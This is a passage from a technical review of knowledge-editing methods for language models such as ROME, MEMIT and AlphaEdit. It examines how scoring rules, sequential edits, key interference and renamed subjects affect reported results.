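Yang and colleagues then changed the scoring one part at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table below shows the results for ROME. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Scoring | Bare question | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, matching tokens, answer cut to the right length | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 96.7 | 85.1 |
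| A language model judges the answer | 95.4 | 78.3 |
| The model stops by itself | 47.8 | 55.6 |

**Prompt format.** The prompt added only the instruction "Please answer the question:", then put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. This format lowered ROME's score by 5.5 points in the first row. Words before the subject's name change its key. ROME averages the key over random openings, but these evidently don't fully cover such wording. The unedited Llama-3-8b usually does better with such instructions, so the loss comes from the edit.

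Under teacher forcing, the scorer replaces each wrong answer token with the correct one before the model predicts the next. If an edited model begins its answer about Grete Stern's husband with "Heinrich", it loses credit for that token, but the scorer then supplies "Horacio" and the model may well get "Coppola" right. When the model writes the answer itself, it continues from "Heinrich" and never reaches "Coppola". *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this as one reason why methods that do well under teacher forcing often do badly when the model writes for itself. For ROME the effect was fairly small, 1.8 points with the bare question and 7.9 with the instruction. Teacher forcing has no effect on single-token answers, because they have no earlier answer tokens to correct.

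Counting matching tokens gives partial credit for wrong answers. For example, a model that names the wrong person with the right surname might get half credit. Replacing the count with a yes-or-no judgement from GPT-4o-mini lowered ROME's score by 1.3 points with the bare question and by 6.8 points with the instruction.

Most of the drop in scores came from requiring the model to end its answer by itself. ROME fell from 95.4 to 47.8 percent with the bare question and from 78.3 to 55.6 percent with the instruction. MEMIT fell from 88.6 to 46.1 percent and from 70.4 to 52.9 percent, respectively. Teacher forcing hides this problem too, because it tests exactly as many tokens as the right answer contains. Ending the answer at the right point affects ROME's score more than correcting the model's mistakes midway, which is the usual complaint about teacher forcing.

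The last row doesn't quite match the main experiment. ROME scored 55.6 percent in that row but 69.1 on the whole of QAEdit, with the same model and seemingly the same conditions. With 3,000 questions, chance can't explain a gap of 13.5 points, but different stop signals might. Yang and colleagues mention full stops, line breaks and the model's end-of-text marker for the main experiment, but only the marker for the controlled test. If the signals did differ, some answers that ended at a full stop in the main experiment and were marked correct would have run on in the controlled test and been marked wrong. Either way, the score is quite sensitive to a detail that few readers would check.

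### Is a right answer followed by errors a failed edit?

Yang and colleagues give examples of three ways in which answers ran on. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, a model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Asked about the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, it gave the edited answer, Mary Kom, and added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, it wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

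Only the last of these casts doubt on the new fact itself. In the other two, the model produces the object the edit was meant to insert. But the judge's instructions count a repeated answer as incorrect, so the Röntgen answer fails. The paper doesn't report how many failures were of each kind, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from this grading choice.

Whether this repetition should count as a failure depends on why someone is editing the model. A company correcting its chatbot can't use one that repeats a name until it is cut off. A researcher testing whether a weight change inserted a fact learns more from the 78.3 percent of answers that were right when cut to length than from the 55.6 percent that were acceptable as a whole. The second figure, the realistic score, also depends on whether the model can still write normally after giving the new answer.

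A plausible explanation for the repetition is that ROME's search for a value rewards a high probability for the new object, regardless of what comes next. The edited vector at the subject's last token also stays available to attention after the model has given its answer, so it may keep making the same words more likely. Another possible explanation is that Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7b are base models, which tend to run on even when unedited because they lack the chat training that teaches a model to stop. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-2-7b-chat has had that training and did no better on QAEdit than Mistral-7b. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how often each unedited model runs on after an answer it already knows.

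### How paraphrase scores of 96 and 45 percent can both be right

Yang and colleagues found that, under the usual scoring, ROME succeeded on only 45.2 percent of CounterFact paraphrases in Llama-2-7b-chat, 46.6 percent in Mistral-7b and 42.2 percent in Llama-3-8b. In 2022, the figure for GPT-2 XL on the same dataset was 96.4 percent.

Most of the difference comes from what counts as a success. In 2022 the new object only had to be more probable than the old one. In 2025 its tokens had to be the model's top predictions. This is hard with CounterFact's paraphrases because many are open-ended. One of them ends "Leonardo Balada worked in", and the edited answer is "Paris". But "the" is also a good next word, as in the sentence about De Gasperi and the Italian Parliament, so a model that has fully learned the edit can still fail by predicting "the".

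The change of model can't explain much of the gap. When Gupta and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B with a corrected ROME, 96.7 percent of paraphrases passed by the 2022 rule. Yang and colleagues' 45.2 percent comes from the chat version of the same model, also edited with a corrected ROME. The models and samples aren't identical, but it's hard to see how these differences could account for 50 points.

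Realistic scoring gives further evidence that open-ended prompts are part of the problem. It lowered almost every other score for ROME, but it raised the CounterFact paraphrase score slightly in Mistral-7b (to 48.8 percent) and by 7 points in Llama-3-8b (to 49.1). Because the judge evaluates the whole answer, it can accept one in which the new object comes a few words late. About half of the paraphrases still failed, so the prompts aren't the only cause, and some edits do stop working when the wording changes.

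### Other re-evaluations

A high score can also include facts that the model could already recall before the edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested Llama2-7B on three common datasets. ROME raised its accuracy to between 95.9 and 97.4 percent, but the unedited model had already scored 37.5 percent on zsRE, 47.4 percent on a set of recent Wikidata facts and 61.4 percent on a set of biographies. They then built HalluEditBench, which contains only questions that the model gets wrong before editing, so every method starts from zero. FT-M, which had scored almost 100 percent on the older datasets, reached only about 60 percent in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They also report a similar drop for MEMIT and generally ranked ROME a little above it.

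This agrees fairly well with the QAEdit results for ROME and MEMIT. The two studies disagree about GRACE, which had the highest efficacy of the seven methods in HalluEditBench and the lowest of the six in QAEdit. Yang and colleagues attribute GRACE's low score in QAEdit mainly to models that gave the right answer and then wrote something wrong, so how each study treats the end of an answer could largely explain the disagreement.

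Requiring an exact match lowers scores much less than letting the model keep generating text. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced CounterFact's comparison of probabilities with an exact match between tokens. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, MEMIT still scored 98.2 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 93.4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But they argue that these scores are misleading because the tests contain no questions to which the new object would be the wrong answer. After an edit that changed an actress's mother tongue from French to English, models often completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English" as well. Across CounterFact, the Llama model completed such negated prompts with the new object 69.4 percent of the time, and Qwen did so 72.2 percent of the time.

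They also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. Qwen, which had scored 93.4 percent on the original prompts after MEMIT edits, got 37.3 percent of these right, which is worse than guessing. I would not read this as proof that the models rejected the new facts. Every such statement is true after the edit, so a model that tends to answer "false" would score badly regardless of what it had learned.

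He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, checked how the original papers on twelve editing methods had tested them. By their count, only one paper had scored edits on answers the model wrote for itself, and its method puts the new fact in the prompt. The count is slightly unfair to ROME, whose free text was read by volunteers, but it is accurate for the headline scores. When He and colleagues tested all twelve methods without teacher forcing, those that change weights did poorly. The simple alternative of storing the new facts as text, looking up the relevant one and adding it to the prompt did better in every setting. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, came to the same conclusion, but the two teams overlap heavily, so the confirmation is not independent.

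Researchers still haven't settled on one scoring rule. *MetaKE* (2026) uses CounterFact's original comparison of probabilities, and *KLOD* (2026) counts matching tokens under teacher forcing. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate from its own tokens but fixes the answer at the length of the correct one. Park and Jo look for the new object in generated text, which they cut to the length of the old or new object, whichever is longer. The last two rules remove the effect of teacher forcing but still cut off the output, which mattered far more than teacher forcing for ROME in the Mirage study. A method could therefore score 95 percent in one 2026 paper and 55 percent in another even if it edits equally well in both.

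### Do specificity scores detect damage?

Single edits seem to do little harm to unrelated facts. Under realistic scoring, Yang and colleagues found that ROME preserved between 92.0 and 95.9 percent of the answers to unrelated questions in QAEdit, depending on the model. The older specificity scores are harder to interpret because the unedited models also score well below 100 percent. On CounterFact, ROME scored 75.4 percent in GPT-2 XL, compared with 78.1 percent for the unedited model. On zsRE, the score was 24.2 percent both before and after the edits.

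These scores compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's, though they are meant to show whether editing changed the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions and found that the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the dataset on only about 33 percent of them. Even where it agreed, it almost never used the same words, so exact matching succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time. Teacher forcing was too lenient, crediting the model with 40.6 percent of the tokens on questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6 percent where it didn't. Once the scorer has supplied "Massachusetts", a model can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing anything about the person in the question.

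Liu and colleagues then tested whether the scores change when the model is damaged. They inserted 2,000 facts into the model in one MEMIT batch and varied λ, the weight that MEMIT gives to old memories, from 1.5 million down to 150. They measured change in the model directly by checking how often the edited and unedited models had the same top prediction for the next token after an unrelated question.

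| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Usual specificity score | Same top prediction as before |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 |
| λ = 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| λ = 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| λ = 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

The usual score moved by less than 3 points, while the model's top prediction changed for about a quarter of the questions. On zsRE, at the usual setting, the token score under teacher forcing even rose from 38.5 to 43.4 percent after the edits, although the top prediction stayed the same for only 43.6 percent of the questions. The old scores were also poor at comparing methods. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten editing methods by specificity on each dataset, the rankings for the two datasets barely agreed under the old scores but agreed well under the new ones.

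Their measure probably overstates the loss of knowledge, however. It uses only the first token of the reply, so a model that used to begin with "The" and now begins with a name counts as changed even if its answer is the same. This may have happened on zsRE, where two thousand edits with short answers may have taught the model to answer briefly. Exact matches with the dataset's short answers rose from 0.2 to 5.2 percent. The shift to brief answers would be a real side effect, and it counted as an improvement under the old scores, but it is a different kind of damage from forgetting a fact, such as who played a character in a film.

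## Experiments with many edits to one model

Most of the scores so far come from models that had received a single edit. Researchers can also make many edits to one model, either in sequence or together in a batch. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights left by earlier edits. ROME can only edit sequentially, while MEMIT can also make a batch of edits at once, or a sequence of batches.

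### Why 10,000 edits can succeed where 1,000 fail

In 2022, Meng and colleagues inserted between 1 and 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, either in one batch with MEMIT or one at a time with ROME. ROME did well up to 10 edits but declined from 32 edits onward. At 10,000 edits, ROME scored 50.2 percent on efficacy, 50.4 on paraphrases and 50.2 on specificity, while MEMIT scored 98.9, 88.6 and 73.7.

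ROME performs worse than its CounterFact scores suggest. CounterFact's tests only check which of two objects the model gives the higher probability, so a model whose predictions are unrelated to the question scores about 50 percent on all three. On zsRE, which requires the correct answer to be the model's top prediction, ROME's specificity after 10,000 edits was 0.9 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for the unedited model.

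In 2025, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 sequential edits with QAEdit questions in three newer models. Under realistic scoring, the models answered no more than 0.2 percent of the edited questions correctly with either method. The table compares efficacy in these tests and in one from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

| Study and dataset | Model | Edits | What counts as success | ROME | MEMIT |
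|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng, CounterFact | GPT-J | 10,000, one batch for MEMIT | New object likelier than old | 50.2 | 98.9 |
| Fang, CounterFact | GPT-J | 2,000, batches of 100 | New object likelier than old | 57.5 | 98.6 |
| Fang, CounterFact | Llama-3-8B | 2,000, batches of 100 | New object likelier than old | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Yang, QAEdit | Llama-3-8b | 1,000, one at a time | Matching tokens, teacher forcing | 3.4 | 0.0 |
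| Yang, QAEdit | Llama-3-8b | 1,000, one at a time | Whole answer judged correct | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Both methods also did very badly on QAEdit under teacher forcing, so realistic scoring isn't the main reason for their low results. CounterFact's scoring rule, however, can hide a collapse. In Fang and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 64.4 percent on CounterFact but only 2.0 percent on zsRE.

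Results vary widely between models. With the same dataset, rule and batch size, MEMIT's efficacy was 98.6 percent in GPT-J and 65.7 percent in Llama-3-8B. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports a similar difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent. After 1,000 sequential MEMIT edits, a Qwen model scored 60.5 percent and a Mistral model 24.3 percent, although the edits themselves scored 100 percent throughout. The experiment used MEMIT statistics estimated from fewer text samples than usual, which may have contributed to the damage.

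Batching matters because a batch calculation uses all the new keys at once. Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, as in the earlier example, and two edits have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If ROME makes them in sequence, the second edit also adds 60 percent of its intended change to the output for the first key, which spoils the first edit. A joint calculation can reach both targets exactly because the two keys point in different directions. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best on QAEdit when it made all its edits in one batch, and much worse as the batches got smaller. But even one batch of 1,000 edits scored below 30 percent in Llama-3-8b, where single MEMIT edits scored 64.9 percent, so sequential editing can't explain the whole decline.

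### Gradual and sudden forgetting

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) inserted four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether earlier edits still held and whether the models could still do four ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

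At first, almost every new ROME edit succeeded under CounterFact's rule, but specificity fell steadily, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and it got worse at the language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all the earlier edits, fail at the language tasks, and stop responding properly to new edits.

Gupta and colleagues call such an edit a disabling edit. To test whether the damage had built up over earlier edits, they made each disabling edit first on a fresh model, and the model still broke. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit.

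MEMIT lasted longer than ROME when researchers made one edit at a time in GPT-J. It reached about 1,400 edits before sudden forgetting set in, and it had lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. The edit that finally broke the model did no such harm when the researchers made it first. MEMIT's collapse therefore seems to come from accumulated damage, while ROME's came from particular edits.

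*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) also describes single ROME edits that broke a model, and found some in all three models tested. The subjects of most of these edits were single common words at the start of the prompt. If a few edits can each break a model, the point of collapse depends on when one of them is made, and reported collapse points vary widely. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL had lost all its earlier ROME edits by the 25th edit. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that about 99 percent of ROME edits still held after 100 edits, though success on paraphrases had dropped to 84 percent with the standard version of the edit.

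### The coding error behind sudden collapse

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues traced the disabling edits to the original code. ROME's formula uses the averaged key k* throughout. In some places, the code used k° instead, the key from the prompt without any random openings:

change in W = (v* − Wk°) × k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k°)

In the correct formula, the denominator compares k* with itself, so it is always positive and usually large. If it compares k* with a different key instead, it can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous.

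For example, let C be the identity, k* = (1, 0) and k° = (0.01, 1). The denominator is 0.01, so the code adds 100 times the residual to the first column of W. The prompt used to make the edit still gets exactly the right value, because its key multiplies that column by only 0.01. But any input with a key near (1, 0) gets about 100 times the intended change. This would explain how an edit can work on its own prompt and still badly damage the model.

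*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also attributes the collapse to the use of two kinds of key, and adds that models represent the first token of a text in an unusual way. This fits the pattern of single-word subjects at the start of prompts. Such a subject is the first token in the bare prompt, but it mostly comes after other text in the prompts used to compute the averaged key, so the two keys can differ greatly.

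The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. After 5,000 sequential edits in GPT-J, it scored 97.9 percent on efficacy and 96.2 percent on paraphrases under CounterFact's rule, compared with 62.4 and 59.1 percent for the original code. Using the bare key everywhere worked about as well, scoring 99.9 and 94.1 percent, so the problem was mixing the two keys.

The correction did not stop the gradual damage. r-ROME's specificity was 80.6 percent when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, but 59.5 percent after 5,000 edits in sequence. For neighbouring subjects, the true object's average lead over the false one shrank from 26 percentage points to 0.2. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the updates still grow over time and that general abilities still decline. Yang and colleagues also used the corrected version, so the coding error can't explain ROME's near-zero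 score on QAEdit.

### Interference between stored keys

Hu and colleagues explain gradual forgetting by the overlap between keys. As the section on the formulas showed, an edit gives every other key some fraction p of its intended change. Adding up these changes over a sequence of n edits gives the total disturbance to the edit numbered j:

disturbance to edit j = sum over later edits i of p(kᵢ, kⱼ) × (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ)

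The term in the last bracket is the residual of edit i, computed with the matrix produced by all the previous edits. If no keys overlapped, every p would be zero and edits could continue without loss. But keys do overlap, and the earliest edits degrade most because the most edits follow them. Yang and colleagues saw this pattern when they gave Llama-3-8b five MEMIT batches of 20 facts each. The first batch scored high initially, but its score fell sharply as they added later batches.

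Hu and colleagues argue that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. That holds if the edits push the output in the same direction, but disturbances in independent directions partly cancel and grow only with the square root of the number of edits. In GPT-2 XL, a random token gets about one eightieth of an edit's intended change, so 1,000 edits of equal size would disturb a typical token by about 0.4 times one edit's intended change if their directions were independent, and by 12.5 times if they were all the same. Real edits probably fall in between, because many CounterFact edits share the same new object.

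Earlier edits may also make later ones more damaging. Once the matrix is distorted, its output for a new key may be further from the target, which makes the residual larger, and the next edit then disturbs the matrix more. This might be why MEMIT's slow decline in GPT-J turned into a sudden collapse.

Key overlap may also explain why results differ between models. Llama-2 models had more overlap than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models. Overlap could explain MEMIT's poor results in Llama-3-8B if Llama-3 resembles Llama-2 in this respect. However, Hu and colleagues' main experiments measure how much keys overlap, and do not test whether the edits with the most overlap are the ones a model forgets. Calling overlap "the fundamental reason" for the failure goes beyond that evidence.

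### The dimensional collapse hypothesis

To find the directions that a model barely uses, Ren and colleagues collect the vectors that a layer produces for many inputs and apply singular value decomposition. This finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how much the vectors vary along it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value in a layer was at least four million times the smallest. They call this unevenness dimensional collapse.

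Their measure of damage is the size of an edit's effect along a direction, divided by the typical size of the model's own signal there:

R = √n · |c| / σ

Here c is the change along the direction, σ is its singular value, and n is the number of inputs. A change of 0.01 is negligible compared with a usual signal of 1 but ten times as large as a signal of 0.001. If successive edits push in the same direction, R grows in proportion to their number. Ren and colleagues suggest that these distortions spread through later layers and damage unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

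After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest values of R were in the weakest directions, but a formula that divides by σ nearly guarantees this. More informatively, larger distortion went with lower efficacy, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. However, the p-values imply only nine data points per method, and over a long sequence of edits distortion would rise and performance would fall even if neither caused the other. For MEMIT, the correlation between distortion and paraphrase generalisation was weak and not statistically significant.

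A bigger difficulty is that R often exceeds 1 in many directions after one edit, yet single ROME edits left more than 90 percent of unrelated QAEdit answers intact. A large relative change in a direction the model hardly uses may not matter. "Collapse" is also a strong word for the layers people usually edit, because the effective number of dimensions in layer 5 was still 79 percent of the maximum. Ren and colleagues describe their account as a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems about right.

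### AlphaEdit: writing where old keys are unaffected

If overlap with old keys causes the damage, a method could avoid it by changing W only in directions that old keys don't use. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues built on MEMIT, tries to do this. It computes K₀K₀ᵀ from 100,000 sampled keys, finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, and builds a matrix P that projects onto those directions. It then replaces each update Δ with ΔP. If an old key k has no component in the kept directions, ΔPk = 0, so the output for k stays the same however large the update is.

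Suppose all the old keys lie along (1, 0) and a new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). AlphaEdit writes the new fact using only the second component, 0.8, so the outputs for the old keys don't change. It also adds a penalty for changing the outputs for keys from earlier edits, so later batches disturb earlier ones less.

After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored between 98.9 and 99.8 percent on CounterFact efficacy in Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. In Llama-3-8B, it scored 94.2 percent on paraphrases, compared with 64.7 percent for MEMIT. This improvement is probably the best evidence that interference with old keys causes much of the damage from sequential edits.

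The protection is only approximate, though. Real keys have at least a small component in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The sample also can't contain every key that matters. Specificity in Llama-3-8B still fell from 89.5 percent before editing to 67.9 percent afterwards.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores at 2,000 edits, but found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether the method or a fault in the published code was responsible. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48 or 49 percent in all four models tested, about what a broken model would score. They suggest that this may happen because the unused directions fill up. But GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8 percent after 10,000 edits, and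 its scores on general language tasks had never collapsed, so an error in the evaluation at 5,000 seems at least as likely. The decline in Llama-3-8B is easier to believe, because its MMLU score fell gradually from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits left the Qwen model at 27.5 percent on MMLU, while MEMIT left it at 60.5 percent.

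### Failures after a single edit

Accumulated damage from earlier edits can't explain why a single edit to a fresh model fails to generalise. Ren and colleagues tested single zsRE edits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They let the model write its own answers and had another language model judge them. ROME succeeded on 36 percent of the original prompts, 42 percent of paraphrases and 18 percent of questions about related facts, such as consequences of the edit. AlphaEdit scored 43, 24 and 9 percent on the same measures. Protecting old keys evidently did not make a new fact easier to use in answering other questions, which is not part of AlphaEdit's objective.

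## Tests with reworded, renamed and reversed prompts

Papers on editing often group several changes to a prompt as "paraphrases". These changes have very different effects under ROME's formula, because the edit applies to a prompt only to the extent that the prompt's key, which comes from the last token of the subject's name, resembles k*.

| Change | Example after the Space Needle edit | Effect on the key |
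|---|---|---|
| Rewording the relation | The Space Needle can be found in … | None |
| Adding text before the subject | The concert sold out in an hour. The Space Needle is located in … | Some shift |
| Renaming the subject | The 1962 World's Fair tower is located in … | A different key |
| Reversing the question | The famous tower in Paris is the … | The subject's key never occurs |

CounterFact's paraphrases appear to cover only the first two changes. In the examples Meng and colleagues give, the subject's name stays in the prompt. They edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, then had it continue a sentence beginning "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie". The model credited him with the first vaccine, so the edit held despite a large change in wording, but the prompt still named him. ROME's paraphrase score of 96.4 percent is therefore weak evidence that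 an edit holds when a prompt uses another name for the subject.

### Rewording the relation

Rewording the relation doesn't change the key, so any failure must come from the value or from later layers. ROME finds the value using a single wording, and attention in later layers may extract different information from that value when the wording changes.

*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark built mainly to test reversed questions. BAKE also includes ordinary paraphrases, which keep the same name but change the sentence template, sometimes adding words before the name. In a test of 4,694 edits scored with CounterFact's lenient rule, ROME's success rate fell from 99.7 percent on the edited prompt to 94.7 percent on paraphrases in LLaMA-2-7B, from 98.0 to 94.6 in GPT-J, and from 98.7 to 91.1 in GPT-2 XL.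 These losses are fairly small, but strict scoring gives much larger ones on CounterFact, partly because CounterFact's open-ended paraphrases have other reasonable continuations.

There is also direct evidence that the key ignores the relation. If it does, two edits to the same subject have the same key, and MEMIT has to store two values in one place. Call the residuals r₁ and r₂. MEMIT's formula then changes the output for the shared key by

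(r₁ + r₂) × q / (1 + 2q)

where q is k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*, as before. For large q this is just the average of the two residuals. An edit about the Space Needle's city and another about its architect would both get this blend.

*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) compares two sets of false facts, one with a different subject for each fact and one with a single subject throughout. Larger batches made almost no difference to the success rate when the subjects differed, but when all the facts shared a subject, success dropped sharply at a batch of two and was below 50 percent at ten. MEMIT can store 10,000 facts about different subjects in GPT-J, so the drop comes from shared keys rather than a lack of space.

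### Adding text before the subject

Text before the subject shifts the key, so the formula predicts that the edit will lose part of its effect. Averaging the key over random openings should reduce this loss, but those openings are only a few tokens long.

Yan and colleagues tested much longer additions and changes to the name itself. They made single edits on a test set of 400 facts and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top prediction. The table gives the percentages.

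| Model and dataset | Method | Edited prompt | 512 unrelated tokens added | Subject renamed | Name's tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 100.0 | 89.8 | 62.6 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, CounterFact | MEMIT | 99.3 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 99.9 | 94.4 | 71.8 | 14.3 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | MEMIT | 99.7 | 94.0 | 82.4 | 28.6 |
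| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 99.6 | 93.9 | 62.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | MEMIT | 99.6 | 96.6 | 74.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, zsRE | ROME | 98.3 | 77.5 | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, zsRE | MEMIT | 95.4 | 89.2 | 65.2 | 22.1 |

Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt lowered scores on CounterFact by 3 to 10 points. The drop was larger on zsRE, about 21 points for ROME in Qwen2-7B and 24 in LLaMA-2-7B. Some of this may have nothing to do with editing, since a model might also do worse on facts it learned in training after reading 512 irrelevant tokens. The scores don't include that comparison.

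Text about the old answer does much more harm. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried three kinds of added text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that mentions it. An example of the third kind is "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", which they put before the edited prompt after an edit that changed the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The table shows how often the edited models went back to the old answer on prompts based on CounterFact.

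| Model | Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ROME | 59.5 | 48.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT | 74.2 | 79.5 | 66.3 |

These rates are higher than they would be for edits in general, because of how the cases were chosen. Xie and colleagues edited models with ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, then kept only the cases in which the added text brought back the old answer. The results show that such reversions happen in fairly recent models, but not how common they are.

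Xie and colleagues also looked at where the old answer came from. With the added text, the new answer was weaker at the subject's last token in the earlier layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (roughly layers 5 to 15), as expected if the text had shifted the key, but it was still stronger than the old one. The old answer appeared later, when attention brought it to the end of the prompt. They conclude that some attention heads in later layers still encode the original knowledge. But all three kinds of added text concern the old answer, and two of them always contain it, so the heads might be copying it from the prompt. A useful control would put a wrong answer before questions about unedited facts and measure how often the model repeats it.

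### Calling the subject by another name

Renaming the subject usually changes its last token, or at least the words before it, so the formula predicts a larger loss. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica fails for "Republic of Slovenia". They asked GPT-4o-mini for ten alternative names for each subject. In LLaMA-2-7B, ROME's success fell from 100.0 to 62.6 percent on prompts where only the subject's name had changed.

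The fall is large, but most edits still worked even though the similarity between the original key and the keys of renamed subjects was generally below 0.4. This supports the earlier point that a fraction of the intended change can be enough to put the new object ahead. The names may also have made the test fairly easy. "Republic of Slovenia" still ends in "Slovenia", whereas a nickname or an abbreviation might share no tokens with the original. RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, also tests renamed subjects, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates this test with Prince and his full name, Prince Rogers Nelson.

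MEMIT did better than ROME on renamed subjects in all three models, possibly because it edits several layers and a new name may shift the key less in some of them than in others. But MEMIT had lower specificity on CounterFact in every model, for example 91.2 percent against ROME's 96.1 in LLaMA-2-7B. Its gain may therefore come partly from its edits affecting more inputs of every kind.

A larger change would make the edit work on some renamed prompts, but it would also affect unrelated subjects with similar keys. To find such subjects, Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys closest to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest unrelated key to Michael Jordan's was at "Kobe", in a passage about career assists, and the closest to the BMW Z3's was at the end of "The Toyota Celica".

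Their unnormalised scores for these two pairs are 3,899 and 3,570. Keys in LLaMA-2-7B have 11,008 entries, so if C is an average over tokens, a typical key would score 11,008 with itself. On that scale, "Kobe" would get about 35 percent of the change meant for Michael Jordan. This is a rough estimate, because a particular name's score with itself can differ a lot from the average. But it is close to the similarity of many renamed subjects, such as "Republic of Slovenia" at 0.35, so a method can't easily extend edits to those names without also affecting "Kobe".

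Many ROME edits seem to be both robust to rewording and specific to one subject, since ROME worked on 62.6 percent of renamed prompts while keeping 96.1 percent of related facts intact. Yan and colleagues' conclusion that a model's internal keys cannot have both properties is therefore too strong as a claim about every edit.

### A separate pathway for keys

If the value can't solve the problem, the keys have to move. Yan and colleagues add a small trained network, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), between the key and the edited matrix:

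new key = k + g(k) × p(k)

Here p(k) is a shift, and g(k) is a gate that controls whether the shift is applied at each token. Ten training steps move the keys of alternative names towards k*, while a second term in the loss keeps k* in place.

In the earlier example, where C is the identity and k* = (1, 0), an alternative name with the key (0.4, 0.9) gets 40 percent of the change. A shift of (0.6, −0.9) moves its key to (1, 0), where it gets the whole change. An unrelated subject with the same original key would also get the whole change, because the network's only input is the key. REP can separate two subjects only if their keys differ in a way the gate can learn.

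With REP, ROME's success on renamed subjects in LLaMA-2-7B rose from 61.0 to 88.0 percent for names used in training, and from 62.6 to 75.5 percent for names not used in training. The second result is the better guide to ordinary use. The gain of up to 66.4 points in the paper's abstract is for EMMET, another editing method, on shuffled names used in training, and few users will ask about a shuffled name such as "ia Sloven".

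The cost was small in LLaMA-2-7B, at most 1.6 points of specificity on CounterFact. It was larger in Qwen2-7B:

| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | Renamed subjects, unseen names | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 74.8 | 90.3 |
| MEMIT with REP | 89.7 | 81.8 |
| EMMET | 70.5 | 92.5 |
| EMMET with REP | 89.2 | 76.4 |

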